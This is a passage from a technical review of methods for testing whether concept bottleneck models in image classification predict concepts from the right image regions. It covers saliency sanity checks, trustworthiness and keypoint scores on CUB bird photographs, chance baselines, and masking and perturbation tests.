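*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on the images used, which makes the test less decisive. If each image contains one main object, a random network and a trained one may both highlight that object for different reasons. The paper instead used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a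 random network.

So failing the test on single-object photographs such as CUB's doesn't rule out a method, and passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, although one correlation measure gave a higher similarity than another.

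### Choosing a method and checking the map

Recent methods for mapping concepts still rely heavily on weighted sums of channels. *CE-FAM* (2025) represents each concept as a weighted combination of activation maps, which ties the concept directly to a region. *ConEx* (2026) averages a concept vector over positions and uses the result to weight the channels. It then scales the map by a fixed reference for the concept, taken from positive examples, which makes maps comparable between images. Methods usually scale each map by its own maximum instead, which makes a faint response look as strong as a clear one.

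The choice of what to explain also matters in vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used nine attribution methods to compare two targets, a single concept vector for the whole dataset and the average of the patches in the image that carried the strongest concept signal. Maps for the patch average generally matched the annotated regions better. The comparison covered only images that contained the concept and had at least one such patch, so it doesn't show what the maps would look like for false positives.

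The table matches each kind of concept predictor with a suitable first choice of map.

| Concept predictor | First choice of map | What the map establishes |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer on average-pooled features | Per-cell split | Exact contribution of each feature-map cell |
| One linear layer on the unpooled feature map | HiResCAM, with the bias added | Exact contribution of each feature-map cell |
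| Several layers after the feature map, as in VGG-16 | HiResCAM and LRP, side by side | An estimate |
| Vision transformer | Attribution to individual patches | An estimate, because the patches exchange information |
| Part-prototypes | The prototype's own similarity map | The best-matching cell, but not what matched |
| Features restricted to a small patch | The patch scores, without attribution | The image patch behind each score |

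When the map is meant to split the model's score exactly, all its cells should add up to that score before negative values are removed. A mismatch means the map comes from the wrong layer or leaves out part of the predictor. It also helps to look at the original grid before enlarging it, and to print the concept score beside it.

The next step is to compare maps for several concepts on the same photograph, including concepts the model predicts as absent. If the maps for "dagger-shaped bill" and "spotted wing" both peak on the bill, the first map is little evidence that the model uses the bill specifically to predict bill shape. The comparison should then be repeated with randomised weights in the backbone. Randomising only the concept predictor is too easy a test for the per-cell split, because the split automatically changes with the predictor's weights.

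A method that estimates a map should first be tested on a model whose concept region is known. The two-object images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* can be adapted for this. For example, one could place two birds side by side, vary their wing colours independently, and train a small model to predict the wing colour of the left bird. A method that highlights both birds in this test is not reliable enough to show whether a CBM used the wing or the belly.

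## Scoring concept maps against annotated parts

A heat map of one photograph can show that a model predicted "grey forehead" from the belly, but not how often it does so. To find out, a tester has to compare maps with annotated parts across many photographs. Huang and colleagues devised the concept trustworthiness score to do this and used it to compare existing CBMs on CUB. The scores are low, but to judge how bad they are, we need to know what an uninformative map would score and which method produced the maps.

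### Calculating the concept trustworthiness score

The score covers only concepts that relate to a body part. For each of them, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird's bounding box and resize the crop, so that all the birds appear at about the same size.
2. Compute the concept map and enlarge it to the size of the input image.
3. Find the map's highest point and centre a box of 90×90 pixels on it.
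4. Count a hit if the annotated part lies inside the box.
5. Take the share of hits among the photographs that contain the concept, then average these shares over all concepts.

As a formula, this is

$$S = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_C}{C}, \qquad h_c = \frac{n_c^{\text{hit}}}{n_c}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $n_c$ the number of photographs that contain concept $c$, and $n_c^{\text{hit}}$ the number of those that count as hits, so $h_c$ is the concept's hit rate. CUB's part annotations are keypoints, so for a concept with one part, a photograph counts as a hit when the keypoint falls in the box.

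Suppose a test has two concepts and six photographs. Four photographs show a grey forehead, and the box contains the forehead in three of them. The other two show a striped wing, and the box contains the wing in one. The hit rates are 0.75 and 0.50, and the score is their average, 0.625, which gives a rare concept the same weight as a common one. Pooling all six photographs would give 4/6, or 0.667, because the forehead appears in more of them.

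Because the box is square, a keypoint that counts as a miss can be closer to the peak than one that counts as a hit. If a map peaks 112 pixels from the left edge and 80 from the top, its box runs from 67 to 157 pixels across and from 35 to 125 down. A keypoint 48 pixels to the right of the peak is a miss, while one 61 pixels away on the diagonal is a hit.

Drawing the box around the keypoint and checking whether it contains the peak would give the same result. So the score is a version of the pointing game, a test that counts how often a map's highest point falls inside a marked region. The average distance that Furby and colleagues measured is another version. Unlike a hit-or-miss score, it shows how far off a miss was, but a few very distant peaks can dominate it.

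The box comes from a benchmark for part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) centred a fixed-size box on the peak of each prototype's map and recorded which of CUB's 15 parts lay inside. Since a prototype has no name to link it to a particular part, they called it consistent if the same part, whichever it was, fell in the box in a large enough share of the test photographs of its class. A concept's name allows a stricter test because it identifies the part where the map should peak. A "grey forehead" map that always peaked on the belly would be perfectly consistent, but its trustworthiness would be close to zero.

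### Scores of existing models

Huang and colleagues tested four existing kinds of CBM on eight backbones pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. Five are convolutional networks (three ResNets and two DenseNets) and three are vision transformers (two DeiTs and a Swin). The table gives the range of results, in percent.

| Model | Trustworthiness, convolutional backbones | Trustworthiness, transformers | Class accuracy, all backbones |
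|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 | 77.2–81.5 |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 | 76.9–82.0 |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 | 77.6–81.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 | 77.3–82.2 |
| Classifier without concepts | – | – | 78.8–83.4 |

Class accuracy doesn't show whether a CBM predicts concepts from the right image regions. Every CBM's class accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the classifier without concepts on the same backbone. Among the standard CBMs, the one built on the Swin transformer had the highest class accuracy, 81.5%, but the lowest trustworthiness, 11.7%.

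The hard CBM did little better than the standard one, averaging 20.0% over the eight backbones compared with 18.9%. This isn't surprising, because passing zeros and ones to the class predictor doesn't restrict where the concept predictor gets its evidence. The post-hoc CBM did best on convolutional networks, but its advantage disappeared on transformers.

The standard CBM's scores are averages, so they don't show how many concepts fail, although Huang and colleagues take them to mean that most of its concepts are untrustworthy. A score of 20% could mean that every concept hits in a fifth of its photographs, or that a fifth of the concepts always hit and the rest never do. The second model would be much more useful, since a user could keep the good concepts and drop the others. Telling these cases apart requires the hit rate for each concept.

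### What other measures reward

The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) replaces the square with a circle. It is the share of image-concept pairs in which the peak lies within a set distance of the keypoint:

$$\text{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb 1\left\{\frac{\lVert q_i - k_i \rVert}{L} < \alpha\right\}.$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $q_i$ the peak, $k_i$ the keypoint and $L$ a reference length. The indicator $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Saralajew and colleagues use this measure and pool all the pairs, so common concepts carry more weight than they do in the trustworthiness score.

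Saralajew and colleagues describe $L$ in a footnote as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula divides by the image width of 224 pixels. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the formula accepts peaks up to about 34 pixels away. If the bounding box filled the whole image, using its diagonal of 317 pixels would raise that limit to 48 pixels and double the accepted area.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters even more. For a patch-based model trained on class-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues report a PCK of 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.42 at 0.15 and 0.95 at 0.50. The 0.95 is weak evidence of accurate localization, because half the image width is enough to reach most of a cropped bird from its middle. The 0.42 is an average over parts whose scores range from 0.80 for the head and bill to 0.01 for the tail.

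A peak is a single point. Other measures first turn the map into an active region by keeping every pixel above a threshold. Jeon and colleagues divide each map by its maximum and keep the values above 0.5. With $A$ for the active region and $B$ for the annotated box around the part, they then calculate three measures:

- Inclusion is the share of concepts for which $A$ contains the part's annotated point.
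- Intersection over union (IoU) is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.
- Box coverage, which Jeon and colleagues call REP, is $|A \cap B| / |B|$, the share of the annotated box that the active region covers.

Four hypothetical maps show how these measures differ. Suppose the annotated box is 40×40 pixels in a 224×224 image, with the part's point at the centre of the box.

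| Active region | Inclusion | IoU | Box coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20, centred on the point | Hit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60×60, centred on the point | Hit | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| The whole image | Hit | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 40×40, shifted 25 pixels to the right | Miss | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A map that covers the whole image gets perfect scores for inclusion and box coverage, although it doesn't locate the part. Only IoU penalises it. But IoU also gives a low score to the small region centred on the part, barely higher than the shifted region's. Penalising small regions makes sense in object detection, where a good region has to match the object's outline, but less so for concepts, because a model may need only a small patch of the wing to detect that the wing is striped.

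The measures can also rank real models differently. On photographs of skin disease, a label-free CBM had higher inclusion than Jeon and colleagues' model (86.6% against 84.6%) but lower IoU (35.3% against 36.9%). On animal photographs, their model had much higher box coverage (70% against 41%) but only slightly higher IoU (29% against 26%). This suggests that their model's active regions were larger, which would explain part of its lead in coverage.

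IoU can't be computed on CUB, because it requires parts with an area and CUB annotates parts as points. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, regard IoU as the rigorous check where segmentations exist. For CUB they instead use a test close to inclusion, which checks whether the concept's heat map contains the part's centre point.

### What an uninformative map would score

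The benchmark of Huang and colleagues does not include a score for a map that carries no information about location. The estimates below of what such a map would score are rough calculations from the box size, not published results.

The share of the image that the box covers depends on the size of the input image, which the paper's main text doesn't state. These backbones usually take 224×224-pixel images, but anyone reusing the benchmark should confirm this in the code. At that size, the box covers 8,100 of 50,176 pixels, or about 16%. In an image 299 pixels wide, the size Furby and colleagues used, it would cover only 9%.

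If the peak landed at random in a 224-pixel image, a part well inside the image would have a 16% chance of falling in the box. The chance drops toward the edges because the peak can't land outside the image. It is about 8% for a part halfway along one side and 4% for a part in a corner. For parts spread evenly over the image, the average is about 13%.

Ten of the twelve transformer scores in the benchmark are below 16%, and seven are below 13%. They therefore give no evidence that the maps found the right part more often than a random peak would. The models may still have used the right parts, because the backbone may mix information between patches so thoroughly that Grad-CAM++, which produced the maps, can't recover where it came from. The ranking of the older models on transformers means little, since most of the differences are small and all the scores are close to chance.

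On convolutional backbones, the standard CBM scores only slightly above chance. With ResNet-18 it scored 22.6%, which is about 8% of the way from chance to a perfect score if chance is 16%. The post-hoc CBM's best result, 46.4% with DenseNet-121, is about 36% of the way. Huang and colleagues' main conclusion therefore still holds for convolutional networks after correcting for chance, and the standard CBM looks even worse than it does on raw scores.

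Random peaks are an easy baseline to beat. A harder one places every peak at the centre of the image. In a cropped photograph, the centre probably lies on or near the bird's body, so this baseline could do well on the wing, back or belly while missing the bill and tail. Its score can be computed from the keypoints without running a model, though the box size alone isn't enough. If a model's belly maps score no higher than this baseline, they don't show that the model can locate the belly.

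The same calculation for PCK at $\alpha = 0.15$ gives a chance level of about 7% for a part well inside the image, less than half that of the 90-pixel box. A PCK of 25% at this threshold is therefore much further above chance than a trustworthiness score of 25%. The patch-based model scores 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.50$, but at that threshold a peak fixed at the image centre would be correct for every part inside a circle that covers 79% of the image.

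### What a hit can hide

The box is large compared with the parts of a bird's head. On a 7×7 feature map, it is nearly three cells across, so a box centred on one cell covers 88% of the three-by-three block around it. In many photographs, a "grey forehead" map could peak on the crown, the eye or the throat and still count as a hit. The score can distinguish the head from the belly much better than the forehead from the crown.

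*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) criticises the earlier prototype benchmark on similar grounds. It calls the benchmark's 72×72-pixel window arbitrary and warns that the window and the limited part annotations can make a prototype look consistent even if it matches the wrong part of the image. It also objects to counting a prototype as consistent only if the same part appears in at least 80% of photographs, and prefers the plain average. The trustworthiness score already averages without a cut-off, but it still uses a fixed box, enlarged to 90×90 pixels. The larger box has 56% more area, which alone raises the chance level for a central part from about 10% to 16%.

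Saralajew and colleagues have a test that makes the size of the box irrelevant. They take two concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and check whether the peak for each concept is closer to its own part than to the other one. The measure is

$$\text{Disc}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb E\left[\mathbb 1\{d(q_{c_1}, k_{c_1}) < d(q_{c_1}, k_{c_2})\}\right],$$

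where $d$ is distance, $q_{c_1}$ is the peak for the first concept, and $k_{c_1}$ and $k_{c_2}$ are the keypoints of the two parts. Chance is 0.5. If a tester scores both concepts on every photograph, a map that peaks in the same place for both will get exactly one of them right, wherever that place is. A bias towards the head or the image centre then gains nothing. The patch-based model with a PCK of 0.42, about six times the chance level, scored only 0.519 on this test.

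The peak's location also doesn't reflect evidence spread over the rest of the image. Suppose the forehead cell contributes 0.10 to a concept score and 30 other cells contribute 0.05 each. The forehead supplies about 6% of the total of 1.60, but the trustworthiness score still counts a hit because the peak is on the forehead. Where the concept score can be split exactly by cell, it helps to also report the share of positive contributions that falls within the expected region.

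The trustworthiness score leaves out every photograph in which the concept is absent. If a model predicted "grey forehead" for brown-headed birds because their bellies are grey, the score would not count those errors. The score does include photographs in which the concept is present but the model failed to predict it. In those photographs, the map's highest point marks only the strongest evidence for a concept the model judged absent. Saralajew and colleagues drop these cases, so their PCK describes only correct predictions.

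Aysel and colleagues treat absent concepts as a separate problem and measure it before looking at location. Their concept existence metric ranks the concepts in an image by how much each contributes to the predicted class, which is the concept score multiplied by the class predictor's weight. It then gives the share of the top $l$ concepts that are present according to the labels:

$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbb 1\{q_j \in \Lambda\},$$

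where $q_j$ is now the concept in position $j$ of the ranking and $\Lambda$ is the set of concepts in the image. If three of the top five concepts are present, the result is 0.6. Aysel and colleagues found that even the concepts most important to a post-hoc CBM's prediction were often not in the image. A location score computed only on present concepts would have missed this failure entirely.

The labels are also a problem here. Huang and colleagues prepared them as for the standard CBM, so the tail may be hidden in some images labeled as having a black tail. It is fairer to leave those images out of a location test, since no peak can be in the right place.

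### Effects of cropping

Cropping keeps the test from becoming too easy. In an uncropped photograph 224 pixels wide, a distant bird might be only 40 pixels long, so a 90-pixel box around any part of it would contain every other part. Huang and colleagues crop because the regions of different concepts are easily confused when the bird is small.

But cropping also removes most of the background. A CBM trained on full photographs might predict "webbed feet" from water, but little water is left in the cropped images. The benchmark's scores therefore mainly measure whether a model confuses one part of the bird with another. They don't show how the same design behaves on full photographs.

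The shape of the crop also matters. Saralajew and colleagues crop around the centre of the bounding box and preserve the bird's proportions. If a tester instead stretches a long, narrow bounding box into a square, 90 pixels covers a different fraction of the bird's length than of its height. A fixed box is then stricter in one direction than the other, by an amount that varies between photographs.

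The class accuracies in the benchmark are also specific to this set-up. The post-hoc CBM with ResNet-18 classified 77.3% of the cropped photographs correctly. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, which used uncropped photographs and only part of the training data, it classified 58.8% correctly. Because both conditions changed, the difference can't be attributed to cropping alone.

### Different models, different maps

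Huang and colleagues also scored their own model, which predicts concepts from part-prototypes. Its final version scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. To map a concept in this model, they averaged the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept. The older models have no built-in concept maps, so Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ for them instead.

A difference between two scores can therefore come from the models, the maps, or both. Some of the older models' misses could be errors in the maps, since Grad-CAM++ can miscalculate each region's contribution even for a single linear layer.

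The prototype maps are not exact either. The model's concept predictor takes in 2,000 prototypes, but the map uses only ten, selected by their weight for the concept regardless of how strongly they responded to the photograph. The final model's training also includes a loss that makes the maps of concepts that share a part more similar and the maps of other concepts less similar. Its maps were therefore trained directly for a property close to the one the benchmark measures, unlike the older models' Grad-CAM++ maps.

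Huang and colleagues say they chose Grad-CAM++ because it performed best among the methods they tried on the older models, so they did not pick a weak method to make their own model look good. The choice may even favour the older models. A method that tends to highlight the annotated parts will score well whichever regions the model used, so the highest-scoring map may not be the most faithful one.

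Independent evidence also supports the poor result of post-hoc CBMs. Aysel and colleagues mapped their concepts without Grad-CAM++, by weighting each channel of the feature map with the concept's own direction. Up to a constant, this splits the concept score exactly by cell. In many cases, the maps still covered the whole bird or picked out the wrong part. So the attribution method can't be the whole explanation, at least for this kind of model. For the standard CBM on a linear layer, the same exact split would take little compute and would settle much of the question.

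A cleaner comparison would score every model with more than one kind of map. Testers could apply the exact split to older models that have a linear concept predictor, and score the prototype model with Grad-CAM++ as well as its own maps. If the prototype model kept its lead with both kinds of map, the lead would be hard to attribute to the choice of map. If it lost most of its lead under Grad-CAM++, the benchmark would have measured mainly how readable each model's maps are.

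### Baselines to report with the score

Three baselines take almost no extra work once the maps exist. Each should use the same photographs, crops, keypoints and box size as the model's own score.

- For the random-peak baseline, pick a cell of the feature map at random, treat its centre as the peak, and average over many repetitions.
- For the image-centre baseline, place every peak at the centre of the crop.
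- For the swapped-concept baseline, score each concept with the map of a concept from another part of the same bird. If the "striped wing" map finds the forehead as often as the "grey forehead" map does, the model's maps are not specific to the concept.

All three should be broken down by part, because the chance level can be higher for the belly than for the tail, and a single average hides that difference. Repeating the calculation with boxes of, say, 45, 72 and 90 pixels is also worthwhile. On a 7×7 grid, a 45-pixel box is little wider than one cell, so some of its misses will come from the coarse grid rather than the model.

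## Testing concepts by hiding or changing parts of the image

The trustworthiness score depends on both the model and the method used to draw the map. A tester can avoid maps by changing part of the image, running the model again and measuring how much the concept score changes. If the "grey forehead" score barely falls after a patch covers the forehead, the model did not need the forehead for its prediction, whatever the heat map shows. Huang and colleagues tried this on a single photograph by removing the head, and Raman and colleagues do it across whole datasets, using metrics that alter the image in different ways.

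### Altering what lies outside the region

Let $g_j(x)$ be the probability the model gives concept $j$ in image $x$, $\mathcal L_j(x)$ the concept's local region, and $k$ the number of concepts. Locality leakage is the largest change an adversary can cause without touching that region:

$$h_{\text{leak}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ |g_j(x') - g_j(x)| \quad \text{where } x'_a = x_a \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal L_j(x).$$

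Raman and colleagues search for $x'$ by projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudging the pixels outside the region in the direction that moves the score most while keeping the pixels inside fixed. A result of 0 means that nothing outside the region can affect the score, and a result of 1 means that changes there can turn a confident "present" into a confident "absent" or the reverse.

The formula doesn't limit how much the outside pixels can change, so Raman and colleagues also tried a variant that penalises distance from the original image. A heavier penalty lowered the leakage, but they could still find slightly altered images with leakage close to 1. Small changes can therefore be enough, though a faint pattern built by an optimiser may be just as unlikely as a drastic change to turn up in a real photograph.

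The locality intervention metric uses only real images. For each concept, the tester looks through the dataset $X$ for another image with the same concept label $c_j$ and the most different score:

$$h_{\text{int}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' \in X,\ c_j(x') = c_j(x)} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|.$$

Two grey foreheads are meant to get the same score however different the rest of the birds are. But the formula doesn't hold the forehead itself fixed, so if one forehead is in shadow, a model that used only foreheads would also give different scores. Class-level labels make this worse, since the forehead may be hidden in one of the two photographs.

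A low value doesn't prove locality either. If every white-tailed bird in the dataset has a white chest, every comparison image for "white tail" also shows a white chest, and a model that uses only the chest will still get a low value.

Raman and colleagues report values of 0.06 on their synthetic shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO for models trained on half of the available concept combinations. These values are surprisingly low for a maximum, because one confident mistake among thousands of comparison photographs would push a concept's term close to 1, and the models surely make some mistakes like that. The published values probably come from a narrower comparison than the formula describes.

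### Masking relevant and irrelevant regions

Masking needs neither an adversary nor a matching second image. Let $M(x, j)$ be the image after a constant value has replaced the local region of concept $j$, and let $S_j(x)$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with it. The relevant and irrelevant masking metrics are

$$h_{\text{rel}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |g_j(M(x,j)) - g_j(x)|,$$

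$$h_{\text{irr}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j(x)|}\sum_{j' \in S_j(x)} |g_j(M(x,j')) - g_j(x)|.$$

A model that respects locality should have a high value for relevant masks and a low value for irrelevant masks. The table gives the averages over three training runs and adds the ratio of the two masking values.

| Images | Model | Leakage | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
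| Synthetic shapes | CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 | 9.6 |
| Synthetic shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 | 1.1 |
| Synthetic shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 1.2 |
| CUB | CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 | 1.1 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 | 1.0 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1.0 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 | 1.1 |
| COCO | CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 | 1.5 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
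| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 | 3.0 |

On CUB, no model responds much more to masking the right part than to masking another one. Raman and colleagues also break down the plain CBM's result in a grid that shows how masking each part affects the concepts of each part. If the model used the right parts, the largest changes would lie on the diagonal, where the masked part and the predicted part are the same, but the grid shows no such pattern. Masking the belly changed the scores for the back by about 0.10, roughly as much as it changed the scores for the belly.

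The plain CBM does better on COCO, where the concepts are whole objects. Bowls and spoons probably vary more independently than the parts of a bird, so training would more strongly favor predicting each one from its own region of the image.

The metric averages changes in probability over all concepts, including the many that are absent from a given photograph and already score near zero. It therefore doesn't measure a loss in accuracy, although Raman and colleagues interpret the values on real photographs, all below 0.15, as a loss of at most 15%. If a quarter of the concepts are present and the probability of each falls by 0.45 while the rest don't change, the average is about 0.11. A value of 0.113 could therefore reflect a large effect on the concepts that are present. Comparing relevant and irrelevant masks is more informative, because the absent concepts lower both values.

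The plain CBM's 0.500 on the synthetic shapes is the best possible result. Each location holds a square or a triangle, presumably equally often. Suppose the model gives "square" a probability of 1 for squares, 0 for triangles, and a fixed $p$ when the shape is masked. Masking then changes the probability by $1-p$ for squares and by $p$ for triangles, which averages to 0.5 whatever $p$ is. So this is the result we would expect if the model got all its information about each shape from that shape.

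### When leakage and masking disagree

Yet the same plain CBM has a leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value. Both results can be right, because many tiny dependencies can produce high leakage while having almost no effect on ordinary images. Suppose a concept score depends on 10,000 irrelevant pixels, with a weight of 0.001 on each. An adversary who changes every pixel by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 5, enough to take the concept's probability from 8% to 92%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.05.

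CEMs show the opposite pattern. Their leakage is lower, at 0.724, but masking an irrelevant region changes their scores almost as much as masking a relevant one, and about seven times as much as it changes the plain CBM's scores. These masking figures may be unreliable because Raman and colleagues write in the table's caption that they did not run masking on the synthetic images, yet the table includes masking results for them.

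Raman and colleagues call CEMs and ProbCBMs "a potential panacea" for locality problems and advise practitioners to use them when possible. They reason that a richer representation of each concept helps the model tell concepts apart. For CEMs, their evidence is lower leakage on synthetic shapes, but the masking results don't support this advice. On CUB, the CEM's scores respond less than the plain CBM's to both irrelevant and relevant masks, so the CEM is less sensitive but not more selective. On COCO, the CEM's values for relevant and irrelevant masks differ by 0.004, while each varies by about 0.01 between training runs. In a separate test, Saralajew and colleagues found that hiding the part a concept refers to lowered a CEM's concept scores barely more than a random mask did.

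The evidence for ProbCBMs is stronger, but only on COCO, where the relevant mask had three times the effect of the irrelevant one, compared with 1.5 times for the plain CBM. Both effects were small, however. These results give little reason to prefer a CEM for ordinary photographs. They give slightly more reason if deliberate tampering is a concern, but a CEM with a leakage of 0.724 still offers little protection.

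### Deletion scores and control masks

Jeon and colleagues restrict their deletion test to concepts that are present, which avoids the dilution by absent ones. They black out the annotated box around the concept's part to get an altered image $\tilde x$. With $s_j$ for the concept score before the sigmoid function $\sigma$, they calculate

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\sigma(s_j(\tilde x))}{\sigma(s_j(x))}, \qquad \text{Difference} = \sigma(s_j(x)) - \sigma(s_j(\tilde x)).$$

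If a probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the ratio is 80% and the difference is 0.18. A low ratio and a large difference suggest that the model used the box. Jeon and colleagues compare their own model with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label the concepts in its training images. The table gives the average differences.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Other animals | Cars | Skin disease |
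|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.164 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 0.177 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.273 |

Their model ranks first on all four datasets, including skin disease, where the label-free CBM's heat maps had contained the annotated point slightly more often. Even so, their model's concept probability on CUB remained at 79% of its original value on average after the part was gone.

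The test has no control, so part of the lead could come from a general sensitivity to black boxes. Jeon and colleagues trained their whole network, while the two rival methods trained only linear layers on top of a fixed backbone. This difference could easily affect how a model responds to damaged images, wherever the damage is.

The probability before deletion also affects the comparison. Dividing the average difference by the average proportional drop gives a rough estimate of it. For VLG-CBM on the animal photographs, with a ratio of 98.67%, the estimate is about 0.98. A probability that high changes little even when the score before the sigmoid falls a lot. For example, a fall in the score from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%. On CUB, the estimates for all three models are between 0.85 and 0.90, so the comparison there is fairer.

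Saralajew and colleagues include the missing control. They blur the part that belongs to a concept, then blur a random area and an unrelated part, and compare the drops. If $\Delta$ is the drop in the concept score, the contrasts are

$$\Delta_{\text{part}} - \Delta_{\text{random}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{part}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated}}.$$

Both should be clearly positive. The random mask controls for the damage any blur would do, and the unrelated part controls for the possibility that the model responds to losing any part of the bird. The control masks need about the same area as the target mask. Otherwise, a large wing will look more important than a small bill because its mask covers more.

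### Reasons for a misleading response

A black patch can change the prediction because the model has never seen one in training. It can also leave evidence behind, since a mask that follows the outline of a bill exactly still shows whether the bill is curved. Raman and colleagues repeated their CUB test with each pixel's average value instead of black and got similar results, again with no diagonal in the grid of parts. The colour of the mask is therefore less likely to explain the findings, but a patch of average colour can still reveal the part's shape. A disc or rectangle with some margin is safer than a mask cut to the outline of the part.

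Blurring has a different weakness. It removes stripes and spots well, but a blurred grey forehead is still grey. For colour concepts, a small drop after blurring may only mean that the colour was still visible.

Hiding a region can also have little effect because another region provides the same evidence. Suppose a model predicts "grey wing" from whichever wing it detects more strongly. Hiding one wing then changes nothing, although the model uses only the wings. Similarly, if the model uses the tail and the chest as interchangeable evidence for "white tail", hiding either one leaves the score high. A tester who hides only the tail would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Hiding both at once would show that the prediction depends on them.

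Raman and colleagues tested larger masks on the tail, covering every pixel within a set distance of it and increasing that distance from 1% to 30% of the image width. They used concepts about the tail's colour and shape that the model predicted with at least 75% confidence. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest did not change them much. Raman and colleagues had expected the scores to drift towards 50% without evidence. For most attributes, they should fall further, to the share of birds that have the attribute, so the small change is more striking than the researchers suggest. Redundancy within the tail is unlikely to explain it, because the largest masks covered the tail and much of its surroundings. The prediction probably came from the rest of the bird.

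### Random combinations of masks on retinal images

Perturbation methods such as LIME explain a prediction by hiding random combinations of image segments. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to concepts in photographs of the retina. It tests the concepts "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" on 40 images, ten from each of four public datasets. The concept scores come from two existing systems that are not CBMs: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model prompted for scores.

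They divided each image into about seven segments, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how each concept score changed. To find which segments matter, they trained a simpler model to predict these changes from which segments were hidden, giving more weight to images closer to the original. The simpler model explained 85% of the variation in the responses with MedSAM and about 51% with the vision-language model. A high percentage means that the responses to masking are predictable, but they could be predictable even if the system relied on the wrong region.

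Their faithfulness measure comes closer to testing whether the model uses the right image region. It is the correlation between how much a mask affects a concept's own evidence and how much the concept's score changes. For blood vessels, the vision-language model's correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 and were statistically significant in all four datasets. MedSAM's correlations were significant in only three of twelve combinations of concept and dataset.

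The vessel result may be weaker than it looks. Vessels spread over most of the retina, so a mask that hides more vessel usually hides more of the image overall. A score that fell with any loss of image would produce a similar correlation. Controlling for the total masked area would show whether the score depends on the vessels specifically. Testing every combination of segments would take little compute, because seven segments allow only 127 combinations that leave something visible.

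Two of Mollapour and colleagues' measures also gave conflicting results for lesions. On one dataset, MedSAM's faithfulness score was higher for lesions, at 0.62, than for the other two concepts. But when they checked whether the most influential segments contained the lesions, the score was 0.22, where random ranking gives 0.5. Segments without lesions usually ranked above those with them. With only ten images per dataset, neither number is very reliable, but the problem would have been missed if they had reported only the high faithfulness correlation.

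They also tested the effect of adding irrelevant details to the image. With a date added, the explanations for MedSAM's optic disc overlapped almost completely with the originals (0.96–0.98, where 1 is identical). For blood vessels, the overlap was 0.66–0.72 with a date and only 0.25–0.43 with a hospital logo. A mask can reveal this kind of sensitivity only if the distracting object is already in the image.

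### Synthetic birds with one attribute replaced

Replacing a part avoids some of the problems with blank patches, since the altered bird still looks like a bird. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 38,400 generated images, each showing a CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model should report yellow if it uses the crown, but blue if it recognises the species and fills in its usual attributes.

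Image generators have trouble drawing a species with a feature it doesn't normally have. When Bader and colleagues prompted one for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, so the researchers generate two images from the same noise, one for "blue jay with a yellow crown" and one for "bird with a yellow crown". At each step, they average the model's two noise estimates in the areas where the estimates are most alike and keep them separate elsewhere. The share of the image that is averaged falls from 100% to zero over the process, so the two images have the same layout but show different birds. They keep only the blue jay image.

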